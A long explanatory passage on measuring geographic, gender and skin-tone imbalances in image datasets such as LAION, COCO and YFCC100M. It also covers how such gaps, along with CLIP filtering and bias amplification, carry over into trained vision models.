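2. Choose a baseline, the set of shares to compare the dataset with.
3. Label a random sample of the images.
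4. Compute each group's representation ratio from the sample and the baseline.
5. Report how many images nobody could label.

The attributes to measure should come from the target population. A team that starts from the dataset's most common tags can't discover that charcoal stoves are missing, because hardly any photos carry that tag. The baseline should also describe the target population, though the right figures may not exist, as with videos.

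Even a small sample can reveal a large gap. Suppose a team labels 1,000 random images and finds that 40 were taken in a region with 20% of the world's people. The region's share of the images is 4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The ratio of its image share to its population share is therefore 0.20 in the sample, and probably between 0.14 and 0.26 in the full dataset.

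Labelling errors add to this uncertainty, and a larger sample doesn't reduce them. Let s be the region's true share, t the fraction of its images that get the right label, and e the fraction of all other images that get the region's label by mistake. The measured share m is then

m = s × t + (1 − s) × e

With s = 4%, t = 90% and e = 1%, m is 4.6%. The team overstates the region's share even though it misses a tenth of the region's images, because the 1% error rate applies to images from elsewhere, and there are 24 times as many of those. For a rare group, false positives therefore affect the measured share more than misses do.

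### Four ways to find out where a photo came from

Geotags are the most direct evidence of where photos were taken. They give the position of the camera, which may differ from that of its subject, such as a distant mountain, and members who add them by hand can get them wrong. The bigger problem is that so many photos lack geotags, as with Rwanda's Flickr images. Datasets scraped from the wider web rarely include reliable coordinates.

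Most of those datasets do come with captions, and many captions mention a place. But "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal, and "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in three steps, called extract, retrieve and predict. First, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the place name from the caption. Software then retrieves the ten closest matches from GeoNames, a database of place names and their countries. Finally, Gemini uses the caption and those candidates to predict a country, or answers "no" if the caption gives no place.

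The team tested the method on three sets of text. Precision is the share of the method's country labels that were right, and recall is the share of the true labels that it found.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| About 57,000 captions, each with a different town inserted, from all over the world | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with low GDP | 0.95 | 0.91 |
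| 5,000 real web captions, which the team labelled by hand | 0.91 | 0.93 |

These are good results. On the worldwide towns, Gemini without the database had a recall of 0.83, and an older program that tags names in text had only 0.41. The ten countries are a weaker test of poor places than they sound, because they include Malta and Uruguay, which have small economies but aren't poor.

Even a correctly read caption can give the wrong place for a photo. Basu and colleagues give "Wooden Framed HOME American Flag" as an example of a caption with a location, but someone could have photographed that frame in any country. Captions also mention objects that aren't in the picture. To remove such images, the team paid crowd workers to mark whether the object was visible in about 600 images for each type of object, then trained a classifier on the answers. Pairs of workers agreed 83.6% of the time, so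 even answers to "Is there a house in this picture?" aren't perfectly reliable.

Guessing the country from the picture alone would avoid the need for captions, but the models the team tried were poor at it. GeoCLIP, which was built for this task, had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.64. Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.61, which rose to 0.97 and 0.85 when it was also given the caption. GeoCLIP identified the right country for 60% of photos of hills but only 20% of photos of kitchens. Some of its apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the captions, which were the source of the "right" answers. The team left out the large commercial models, which would probably do better, because of their cost. A model trained on geographically skewed photos may still assign too many pictures to the countries that appear most in its training data.

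Dataset builders usually use human annotators to label anything visible, such as whether a scene is indoors. Annotators are slow and expensive, and most people, like GeoCLIP, could not name the country from a photo of an unfamiliar kitchen. The photographer is the best source for the country, but few dataset builders ask photographers for it.

### Web-scraped datasets have the same skew

Flickr's members are an unusual group, but Basu and colleagues' results suggest that collecting from the whole web would not remove the skew. They applied their method to three large collections of images with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en (a cleaned version of the English part of LAION-5B), DataComp1B and Conceptual 12M. The first two come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the third from Google's own crawlers.

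The team chose 20 objects that exist almost everywhere and are common in such datasets, including houses, kitchens, toilets, roads, beaches, flags and wedding dresses. For each object, they took up to a million captions containing the word from each dataset. Averaged over the objects and datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions with a location, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION2B-en, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the located captions, and 12 of the top 15 were the same in all three datasets.

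That agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the datasets draw on the same archive. But the pattern also resembles earlier counts for ImageNet and Open Images, which found mostly North American and European pictures. Collecting images from beyond a single platform doesn't remove the skew. It is harder to tell whether it reduces the skew, since nobody has measured the same 20 objects on Flickr with the same method.

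Across the datasets, the number of images from a country correlated strongly with its nominal GDP (0.82). In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation was 0.84 for GDP but only 0.34 for the number of internet users and 0.26 for population. If the team used raw counts, the United States may account for much of the 0.82 correlation, because it is so far ahead in both images and GDP. For images of houses, the correlation with GDP was only 0.28. Europe supplied 60.8% of the located house images, and one of the team's sample captions is a British property advertisement, so estate agents' advertisements may have affected the number of house images more than national wealth did.

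The regions represented depended heavily on the caption language. In the Spanish captions from Re-LAION, 26.4% of the located items came from South America, compared with 1.6% in the English ones. Japanese and Hindi captions mostly pointed to Asia. A builder who wants more images from Peru or Argentina can get them by collecting images with Spanish captions. But Africa's share stayed between 1.0% and 3.9% in every language and dataset the team examined. They didn't test French, Arabic, Portuguese or Swahili, which would be the obvious languages to try for African images.

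### Africa's share against two baselines

Calling 3.8% too low requires a baseline and a threshold for how far a share can differ from it. Basu and colleagues count a country as under-represented if its representation ratio is below 0.67 (two-thirds) and over-represented if it is above 1.5. An earlier study of language models inspired this rule but used a factor of three. Basu and colleagues chose 1.5 to catch smaller differences.

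Africa has 19% of the world's people in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about Africa’s population growth*. Its share of the world economy is less certain. The Financial Gazette's *Africa’s biggest economies* (2026) gives IMF figures of about $2.83 trillion for Africa and $123.58 trillion for the world, while ATQ News reports $3.6 trillion for Africa from the IMF's April 2026 outlook. The last row of the table divides the $3.6 trillion by the same world figure.

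| Baseline | Africa's share | Representation ratio of 3.8% | Result under the 1.5-fold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 19% | 0.2 | Under-represented |
| World GDP, lower estimate | 2.3% | 1.7 | Over-represented |
| World GDP, higher estimate | 2.9% | 1.3 | Neither |

So the same 3.8% is a fivefold shortage of images or a modest surplus, depending on the baseline. Even choosing between two estimates of one baseline changes whether Africa appears under- or overrepresented. The population figure is for 2026, but crawlers collected these images earlier, when Africa's share of the population was slightly smaller. Using that smaller share would raise the first ratio only a little.

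Population is a better baseline than GDP for a dataset about how people live. A dataset that matched GDP exactly would have one African image for every six or seven in a dataset that matched population. GDP does help to explain why Africa has so few images, because richer economies put more shops, hotels and property advertisements online. A GDP baseline would make sense for studying whether African businesses appear in the web's commercial photographs in proportion to the size of their economies.

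Population isn't always the right baseline for an object. Landlocked countries, for example, have few beaches, however many people live there. Basu and colleagues therefore looked for a separate baseline for each of the 20 objects and found usable figures for eight. The results below are for Re-LAION2B-en.

| Object | Baseline | Countries under-represented | Countries over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
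| House | Number of households | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Car | Motor vehicles per person | 47.1% | 21.1% |
| Hotel | UN tourism statistics | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Road | Size of the road network | 23.9% | 38.0% |
| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2% | 14.1% |
| Island | Number of islands | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Jewellery | Annual jewellery exports | 14.1% | 70.8% |

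On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often fell short.

Some of these baselines are weak. Average elevation ignores a country's size, so Bhutan gets about four times the weight of the United States, and it doesn't distinguish a high plateau from a mountain range. This alone could make more than half of all countries look short of mountain photos. Vehicles per person gives small rich countries a higher baseline than India unless it is multiplied by population. A few countries export most of the world's jewellery, so the rest have baselines near zero and a handful of photos can make them "over-represented". The figures for houses and roads are more believable. All the percentages also count countries equally, so a shortage of images from Tuvalu weighs as much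 as a shortage from Nigeria.

### The captions that name no place

These shares all leave out images whose captions had no usable location, which made up 55.1% of Re-LAION2B-en, 57.6% of DataComp1B and 58.0% of Conceptual 12M. This proportion is much higher for some objects than for others, as the table shows for Re-LAION2B-en. The third column gives GeoCLIP's accuracy on a smaller test set of located images from nine countries, and the last divides Africa's share by its 19% of world population.

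| Object | Captions with no location | GeoCLIP picks the right country | Africa's share of located captions | Ratio to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 12.8% | 57% | 4.0% | 0.21 |
| Flag | 19.8% | 45% | 6.4% | 0.34 |
| House | 37.1% | 40% | 2.8% | 0.15 |
| Road | 41.3% | 55% | 4.3% | 0.23 |
| Car | 66.8% | 32% | 2.6% | 0.14 |
| Kitchen | 83.0% | 20% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Toilet | 87.9% | 19% | 1.8% | 0.09 |

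Captions and image models both work worst for locating photos taken inside homes. About one in six kitchen photos has a location label, and GeoCLIP would give the wrong location for most of the others.

Kitchen photos whose captions name a place are probably not typical. People mention a place when it matters to the reader, as in an advertisement for kitchen countertops in Calgary, and have less reason to when showing off a new kitchen to friends. Photographers may also leave out their own country because they take it for granted, so the true share of American images could be even higher than the captions suggest.

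In Re-LAION2B-en, 44.9% of captions have a location, and Africa accounts for 3.7% of those. For Africa's share of all images to match its 19% share of the world's population, about 31% of the images without a location would have to come from there, more than eight times its share of the located ones. That is very unlikely, so we can be confident that Africa has fewer images than its population would suggest. We could be much less confident about a single country whose share of located images was 0.6 or 0.7 times its share of population, because a modest difference between located and unlocated images could account for the gap.

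A team using a Flickr dataset can partly check whether its geotagged photos come from the same mix of countries as the rest. A photo without a geotag may come from a member who took three geotagged photos in Kigali the same afternoon. The team could use such clues to locate a random sample of the untagged photos, then compare each country's share of that sample with its share of the geotagged photos. If the shares differ, the team should publish both sets. Basu and colleagues ask future dataset builders to record where images come from when they collect them, which would be more reliable than working it out afterwards.

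### How varied each country's images are

A thousand photos of a country may all show the same kind of scene. To measure this, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different images a collection is worth. A model first turns each image into a list of numbers, and a similarity function compares every pair. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of the resulting table of similarities, divided by the number of images, then

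Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all the images are identical and equals the number of images if they have nothing in common. If four images form two pairs of duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common with each other, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0 and the score is 2.

In Re-LAION2B-en, the variety score averaged 9.2 across combinations of object and country with more than 100 images. Images of shops were the most varied, at about 16, while kitchens and bedrooms scored 4.6. Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the link was moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.67 in DataComp1B.

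Norway had 715 images of roads and a score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian roads mostly ran through scenic landscapes. The Mexican images included more people and cars, and their captions mentioned police and migrants more often. Mexico's images are more varied partly because news photographs show its roads when something has gone wrong, so a builder can't use the score to judge whether a country's coverage is good.

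The team also examined what a model had learned from this material, using Stable Diffusion v1.3, a 2022 image generator trained only on the English part of LAION. For each object and country, they generated 250 images with prompts such as "photo of a car in India" and compared them with real images that had short captions. The real images were 2.7 times as varied by the Vendi score. Most generated images looked like some real image, but almost no real images had a close match among the generated ones. Generated Indian cars looked old and battered, although the training data contained all sorts of Indian cars.

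This is a warning about stereotypes, but it doesn't show that a shortage of images caused them. The generator's coverage was close to zero on every continent, including those with plenty of training images. Generated American kitchens were less varied (1.67) than generated Moroccan ones (2.52), although the dataset had 30,818 American kitchens and only 144 Moroccan ones. Some of the "Moroccan kitchens" contained no kitchen, which raised their score. The team acknowledges that the short prompts also account for some of the sameness. A test of a 2022 model is also weak evidence about the generators of late 2026.

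### Objects, people and places in REVISE

Country totals don't describe what the pictures show. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free tool of the same name that looks for unusual patterns in an image dataset. The user supplies the images and any existing labels, and the tool computes many measures for objects, people and geography. Some of these measures follow, with what the researchers found when they ran the tool.

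| Measure | How it works | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Object counts | Compares an object with similar ones | COCO has about twice as many ovens and refrigerators as the average appliance, and few toasters |
| Object size | Share of the image that the object fills | 77% of COCO's aeroplanes fill more than 9.3% of the image, because few are in the sky |
| Objects together | How often two things share an image | In COCO, people appear in 55% of images with cake and 15% of those with broccoli |
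| Variety of scenes | Entropy across 16 kinds of scene | COCO's baseball gloves are nearly always on sports fields |
| Prominence of people | Share of the image a person fills, and distance from the centre | In COCO, men fill 26.8% of the image on average and women 13.8% |
| Images per resident | A country's images divided by its population | In YFCC100M the United States is far ahead and Africa has very few |
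| Distinctive tags | A tag's share of one country's tags, divided by its share elsewhere | In YFCC100M, "wildlife" is 86 times as common for Kiribati, and "mosque" 30 times for Iran |

Another measure estimates whether a person is using an object or just standing near it:

distance = (gap between the centres of person and object) / √(person's area × object's area)

Dividing by the areas corrects for things looking closer together when they are far from the camera. Open Images has about as many women as men in pictures of organs, but by this measure the men are closer to the organs. The men are often playing, while many of the women are just in the same room, a difference that a simple count would not show. Wang and colleagues checked the measure by labelling pictures of six objects by hand. Its accuracy in separating use from mere presence was 88% for guitars but only 67% for balls and tables,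 so it is better for spotting a pattern than for judging a single image.

The geography measures also cover who took the photos. Wang and colleagues classed YFCC100M's photographers as locals or visitors by the language and content of their tags. They estimate that visitors took most of the photos in about 47% of the 196 countries. The method probably overestimates the visitors' share in places where locals tag in English, but the result still agrees in direction with the comparison of profiles in *Flickr Africa*. Wang and colleagues found no notable visual difference between locals' and visitors' photos, though the general image model they used might well miss things a resident would notice.

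Many of these measures compare one part of a dataset with another. The ratio of 86 for Kiribati means that "wildlife" is a larger share of its tags than of other countries' tags in YFCC100M. It doesn't show that the dataset exaggerates Kiribati's wildlife, because the country may have a lot of it. This kind of comparison is also bad at detecting absences, especially in the countries with the fewest photos. Wang and colleagues report that most of the statistically significant shortages of tags were in the United States, because no other country had enough photos to distinguish a shortage from chance.

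The paper leaves it to the user to decide which patterns are a problem. For instance, "safari" is slightly less common in American tags than elsewhere, but this difference doesn't need to be corrected.

### Skin tone and gender in COCO

COCO's labels cover objects but not people's skin tone. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) added skin tone labels to part of the dataset. They started with the 40,504 images in COCO's 2014 validation set and kept only people who filled at least 5,500 pixels, since smaller figures are hard to make out. This left 28,315 people in 15,762 images.

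Three crowd workers labeled each person as male or female and picked a skin type from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to the sun. They could answer "unsure" to either question. Each batch of 50 images included five with known answers, and the researchers accepted work only from people who got those right. The final label was the one most workers chose.

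| Perceived attribute | Share of the 28,315 people |
|---|---|
| Male | 47.4% |
| Female | 23.7% |
| Gender unsure or no agreement | 28.8% |
| Lighter skin (types 1 to 3) | 61.0% |
| Darker skin (types 4 to 6) | 8.1% |
| Skin type unsure or no agreement | 30.9% |

Lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people, and men were twice as common as women. Skin types 5 and 6 together made up 3.6%. Darker-skinned women were the main subject of 226 images, or 1.4%. Having so few images is a coverage problem whatever the right proportions are. If a model made mistakes on 10% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ±3.9 percentage points.

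The skin-tone figures can't be turned into a representation ratio, because nobody has counted the world's population by Fitzpatrick type. Women make up half of the world's population but only a third of the people with a gender label in COCO, so their ratio is 0.67, right at the limit that Basu and colleagues use for countries.

The unlabelled people make this less certain. Women's share would be 23.7% if all of them were men and 52.5% if all were women. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough that the "unsure" answers belong in the results. The same calculation puts the share of darker-skinned people between 8.1% and 39.0%.

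Wang and colleagues combined these skin-tone labels with the locations of the COCO photos they could trace on Flickr. North America and Europe supplied 85.5% of the images of lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of the images of darker-skinned people. Most of the traced images of darker-skinned people therefore came from regions where only a small minority of the world's darker-skinned people live. A dataset builder who checked only skin tone could balance the totals by adding photos from Chicago and London and still have almost none from Lagos or Chennai. Wang and colleagues also found that darker-skinned people tended to be smaller in the picture and further from the centre.

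Zhao and colleagues then tested six image-captioning systems. Four of them scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on images of lighter-skinned people by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human captions. The gap was small, since their overall scores were above 90. A second measure, based on whether a caption identifies the right objects and relationships, showed no clear difference. A 7.5-fold imbalance in the data evidently need not produce a similarly large gap in a model's performance.

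### Why a guess from appearance differs from what people say about themselves

The workers recorded how strangers looked to them, which could differ from how those people would describe themselves. The form had no option for people who are neither male nor female. Workers disagreed about gender most often for children, people with hidden faces, and people who didn't fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair. These people are more likely than others to end up without a label, so the data on them is also the least complete.

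Skin tone is a poor stand-in for race, which depends on ancestry, culture and how a society classifies people. It is also hard to judge from a photo, because lighting and camera settings change it. On average, two workers who rated the same person differed by nearly a full step on the six-step scale. Most workers were white (77.1%) and most were male (63.2%), so Zhao and colleagues checked whether this mattered. Pairs of workers from the same racial group differed by about as much (0.870 steps) as pairs from different groups (0.857). This suggests that other workers would have given similar labels, but it doesn't show that the labels match what the people in the photos would have said.

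Gender labels taken from captions are less reliable. Earlier researchers had labelled a COCO image male if any of its captions mentioned a man and none mentioned a woman, and the reverse for female. Zhao and colleagues' workers agreed with the label for 66.3% of the 5,413 images labelled this way and disagreed for 1.4%. For the remaining 32.3%, they found no single gender label reliable, for instance because the person was too small.

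Caption writers seem to have guessed in such cases, usually that the person was male. Wang and colleagues picked out images in which the person was tiny or a face detector found no face. In COCO, 77% of these had a male label, and in Open Images 69% did. The imbalance was greatest in outdoor transport scenes, where male labels were 4.5 times as common as female ones. A count that relies on such labels will include too many men, especially near vehicles and sports fields, and a dataset builder might then try to correct an imbalance that the annotators' guesses partly created.

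Race is even harder to count from captions. COCO's caption writers mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white. A search for racial terms would find almost nobody, and it would be 18 times as likely to find a given Black person as a given white person.

Some attributes can't be reliably identified from a photograph. A builder can count wheelchairs and white canes, but that doesn't measure how many people are deaf or have epilepsy, chronic pain or a learning disability. Clothing sometimes indicates a religion, but people of the same faith may dress differently, and most believers wear nothing that identifies their faith. Caste isn't visible at all, and a model that inferred it from clothes or skin tone would repeat a prejudice. Sexual orientation, immigration status and most illnesses aren't visible either.

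For these attributes, outside figures are often better than the dataset's own. India's census counts religion and Scheduled Castes, which provides a baseline, but photos can't show what share of the people in them belong to each group. The only sound way to find out is to ask those people, as was done for several personal attributes in the FHIBE dataset. This is rarely possible for old Flickr photos of strangers, so a builder who uses them should list these attributes as unmeasured. If the results leave the attributes out, readers could assume that someone checked and found no gap.

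## Working out how a gap in the data becomes an error in the model

The size of a gap doesn't show how much damage it will do. COCO's large skin-tone imbalance came with only a small difference in captioning quality, but other gaps make a model useless for the people missing from the data. The damage depends on how models learn from examples and on the tasks they are then used for.

### A small group hardly moves the average

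Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training images. (Strictly, it reduces a "loss", which also penalises misplaced confidence, but the weighting works the same way.) When the images fall into groups, the average is a weighted sum:

total error = Σ (group's share of the images) × (error on that group)

Suppose a team is training a model to recognise stoves, and 95% of its photos show gas or electric cookers while 5% show charcoal stoves. Training could produce either of two models.

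| | Error on gas and electric | Error on charcoal | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 30% | 5.30% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 12% | 5.35% |

Model 1 has the lower average error, although it misses 30% of the charcoal stoves and Model 2 misses only 12%. Model 2's 18-point advantage on charcoal lowers its average error by 0.90 points, but being one point worse on everything else raises it by 0.95 points. Model 2 would have the lower average if charcoal stoves made up more than one photo in 19, or about 5.3%. If half of the eventual users cook on charcoal, Model 1 will be wrong 17% of the time and Model 2 only 8.5%.

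Testing on photos with the same 95:5 split would also favour Model 1, so the team might never notice. The conflict isn't inevitable, though, because a larger model might have error rates of 4% and 12%, and training would then favour it over both.

### How much a group's own photos matter

A group with few photos also gives the model less to learn from. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for this:

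error on group g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls as those numbers grow, σ and τ set how much each number matters, and δ is the error that no amount of data removes. These five parameters can differ between groups.

The team estimated the values by training models on many subsets of five datasets, two of them image datasets. In the first image dataset, the model classified small pictures by whether their subject travels by air or by land. The groups were animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The estimate of τ was practically zero for both groups, so nearly all the improvement on each group came from its own pictures. With the fitted p of 0.47, doubling the number of animal pictures would cut the error on animals by about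 28%, and ten times as many would cut it by about two-thirds.

In the second image set, the model had to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Patients aged 55 and over benefited almost entirely from images of their own age group, while younger patients benefited from images of both groups. In the three datasets without images (book reviews, online-course records and census records), the total number of examples mattered more. A group's own data therefore seem to matter most for images, though two image sets are limited evidence for a general rule.

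Because the first few examples of a group reduce error most, even a team that cares only about average error should collect more than a proportional share of its photos from small groups. If all groups are equally hard to learn, the formula gives the lowest average error when each group's share of the data is proportional to its share of the population raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p at 0.5, a group that makes up 5% of users should supply about 12% of the photos.

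The formula is useful as a guide to direction, but unreliable for calculating exact shares. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to work out the best split between genres for a dataset of 40,000. Over ten repeats with different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

The formula also assumes that extra data from other groups never hurts, but this assumption failed on the skin images. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all benign. Training without that study's images raised the model's chance of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

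In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found similar diminishing returns in CLIP-style models, including some trained on 15 million captioned photos from YFCC100M. For each of 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, they counted the training images that had the concept in both the picture and its caption, then compared that count with the models' accuracy on the concept. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the count grew tenfold. The pattern held after they removed the 50 million training images that most resembled the test images.

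So 900 more photos of an object that has 100 should help about as much as 90,000 more of an object that has 10,000. This means relatively few photos could improve a model's results on rare objects, if someone can find them. Another web dataset may not supply them, because the same concepts tend to be rare in all the collections Udandarao and colleagues examined.

### When the same word covers different things

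A model trained on many photos labelled "stove" can still fail to recognise the stoves its users own. *GeoNet*, a 2023 paper, helps to separate the possible reasons. It introduced a benchmark for testing whether models trained in one part of the world work in another, and it distinguishes between how often a label appears (the "prior"), what the object looks like ("design") and what surrounds it ("context"). The examples below are invented.

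| What differs between the data and use | Example | Do more photos from the same source help? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The data have few photos of soap, but the soap looks like the users' soap | Yes |
| Design | "House" means a detached home with a pitched roof in the data, and a flat-roofed compound in use | Hardly |
| Context | Stoves stand in fitted kitchens in the data, and on the ground outdoors in use | Hardly |

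Design and context are both changes in what a label means in practice. In symbols, a frequency shift changes P(label), while a meaning shift changes P(image | label), the chance that a thing with that label looks a certain way. A model that estimates the probability of each label combines the two:

P(label | image) ∝ P(image | label) × P(label)

Suppose a model is given a photo of a pale block on a dish. Its training data had nine photos of cheese for every photo of soap, and pale blocks were equally typical of both, so it answers "cheese" with 90% confidence. If its users photograph cheese and soap equally often, the developer can divide the odds by nine to get an even chance, without collecting new photos. But if almost all the soap in the training data came in pump bottles, P(image | soap) is close to zero for a pale block. The model will then give "cheese" a probability close to 1, even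 if the developer adds more photos of pump bottles.

Many real cases lie in between, because the data contain some examples of the users' version of the object, but very few. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) calls this subpopulation shift, a change in the mix of types within one label. If 2% of a source's soap photos show bars, collecting 10,000 more soap photos from that source would add 200 photos of bars. Collecting 250 photos from users' own homes would add the same number if 80% of the users have bar soap.

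Differences in culture, climate and income can change what things with the same label look like. *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition* (2024) gives the example of "tools" in Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household objects from many countries. The tools' designs and surroundings vary widely. How often each label appears doesn't fully explain why models do worse in new places. In *GeoNet*, gaps between regions remained after the researchers accounted for label frequency.

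### Whether models copy a skew or exaggerate it

Models also learn which people, objects and backgrounds tend to appear together. This is often useful, since a blurred shape beside a plate is probably a fork. But a model can learn that a person beside a motorbike is probably a man, because that was usually true in its training photos.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) traced such associations from a dataset to the models. They used software to find about 200 million people in the images and label each one's apparent gender and race or ethnicity. In images whose captions contained crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than the dataset's baseline would predict, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. People who looked white appeared 22% less often.

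For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the team then calculated how often the matching photos showed women rather than men, and how much more strongly CLIP models trained on the dataset linked the word to one gender than the other. A linear fit predicting the second measure from the first explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which pictures they used to probe the model. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% to 64%. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

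This is good evidence that associations in the data largely determine which words a model treats as male or female. It doesn't show whether the model exaggerates those associations, because the percentages measure how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. The points would fit a line perfectly even if the model doubled every skew in its data.

A model can exaggerate the bias in its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines it as the difference between the bias in a trained model and the bias already in its data. A model that reproduces the bias in its data exactly therefore has no amplification, even if its results are unfair.

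A model trained to minimise error can amplify an imbalance in its data. For example, suppose a model has to label 100 photos of women holding a tool that is too blurred to identify, and 70% of such tools are spatulas and 30% are screwdrivers, both in the training data and in these photos. A model that labels every tool a spatula is right for 70 photos. One that keeps the 70:30 mix by guessing at random is right for only 58 on average (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The first model is more accurate, but it increases the share of spatulas from 70% in the training data to 100% in its predictions.

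*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) fits this account. It used a simple image-classification task in which the bias could be controlled. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, as gender is easier to recognise here than the tool. The strength of the amplification also varied with the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. The experiments in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) produced amplification even without an imbalance in the data.

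For image generators, some of the apparent amplification comes from the way researchers measure it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with its training images. They defined amplification for each occupation as

|% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

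Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the generated images were 15 points further from an even split. But captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the gender, compared with 30% for men. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. When the training captions for engineers also left it out, only 10% of the images showed women, the same as in the generated images. The average gap between training and generated images across all occupations shrank as the researchers made the comparison fairer.

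| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions with no gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |

When the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification was minimal. This is a convincing objection to the larger estimates, but someone who types "engineer" still gets women in only 10% of the pictures, although women appeared in a quarter of the training images of engineers. Dataset builders might try changing the captions, because captions that mention gender only when it is surprising are part of the cause.

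More data from the same kind of source doesn't remove these associations. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind on one, ten and 100 billion image-text pairs. The models matched random ImageNet pictures with "Male" rather than "Female" 83% to 88% of the time, with no consistent improvement on the larger datasets. Links between gender and occupations such as "secretary" and "manager" didn't weaken either.

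### How CLIP's scores shape later datasets

A skewed model can also affect data collected later. LAION, for instance, used CLIP to discard web images whose captions didn't seem to describe them.

CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers, u, and a text into another, v. The score is the cosine similarity between the two:

score = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The score is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. LAION-400M kept pairs that scored above 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B used a cut-off of 0.28. This step removed roughly nine in ten of the about 50 billion pairs that LAION-5B began with. *Filter Like You Test* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for CLIP, reports that several later filters also build on this score.

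A low CLIP score can mean that the caption is bad, or that CLIP doesn't understand it. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined what filtering by CLIP score removes. They took 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's raw material and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as DataComp's makers had done.

In a sample of 100,000 image-caption pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter. Since 30% of all pairs passed, the rate for the other languages combined must have been about 20%, and English must have risen to about 57% of the filtered data. CLIP learned from English captions, so it may score an accurate Hindi caption as noise. Websites with non-Western country domains also tended to lose more of their images. Among English text alone, the differences between Western and non-Western countries were smaller and sometimes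 disappeared.

To study images of people, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face-analysis software on about 11,000 images with a single face. Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The filter was especially likely to remove images of older women, but images of girls and young women passed more often than those of boys and young men. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. The researchers call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more from groups that were already scarce.

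The pattern isn't universal. When the team sorted the faces by race, the pass rate was lowest for those classed as Asian and then rose for white, Latino and Black faces, in that order, so white faces, the largest group, did worse than two much smaller groups. The study also doesn't show that CLIP rejected pictures because of who was in them, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions. Images from stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rates, probably because those sites describe their pictures in order to sell them. Whatever the cause, the people in the rejected pictures are missing from the next model's training data.

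Two studies tested how filtering affects that next model. In one, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind compared five billion image-text pairs chosen by CLIP with an unfiltered English sample of the same size. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered data did better on standard tests such as ImageNet but worse on tests of cultural diversity. Because both sets were in English, the loss of other languages can't explain the difference.

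In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the language filter by training one set of models only on images with English captions and another on images from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. The English-only models did 2.1 points better on ImageNet but 5.6 points worse at naming landmarks from around the world, and they had a wider performance gap between rich and poor households. One English-only model labelled Tehran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Toronto, while a model trained on worldwide data got it right.

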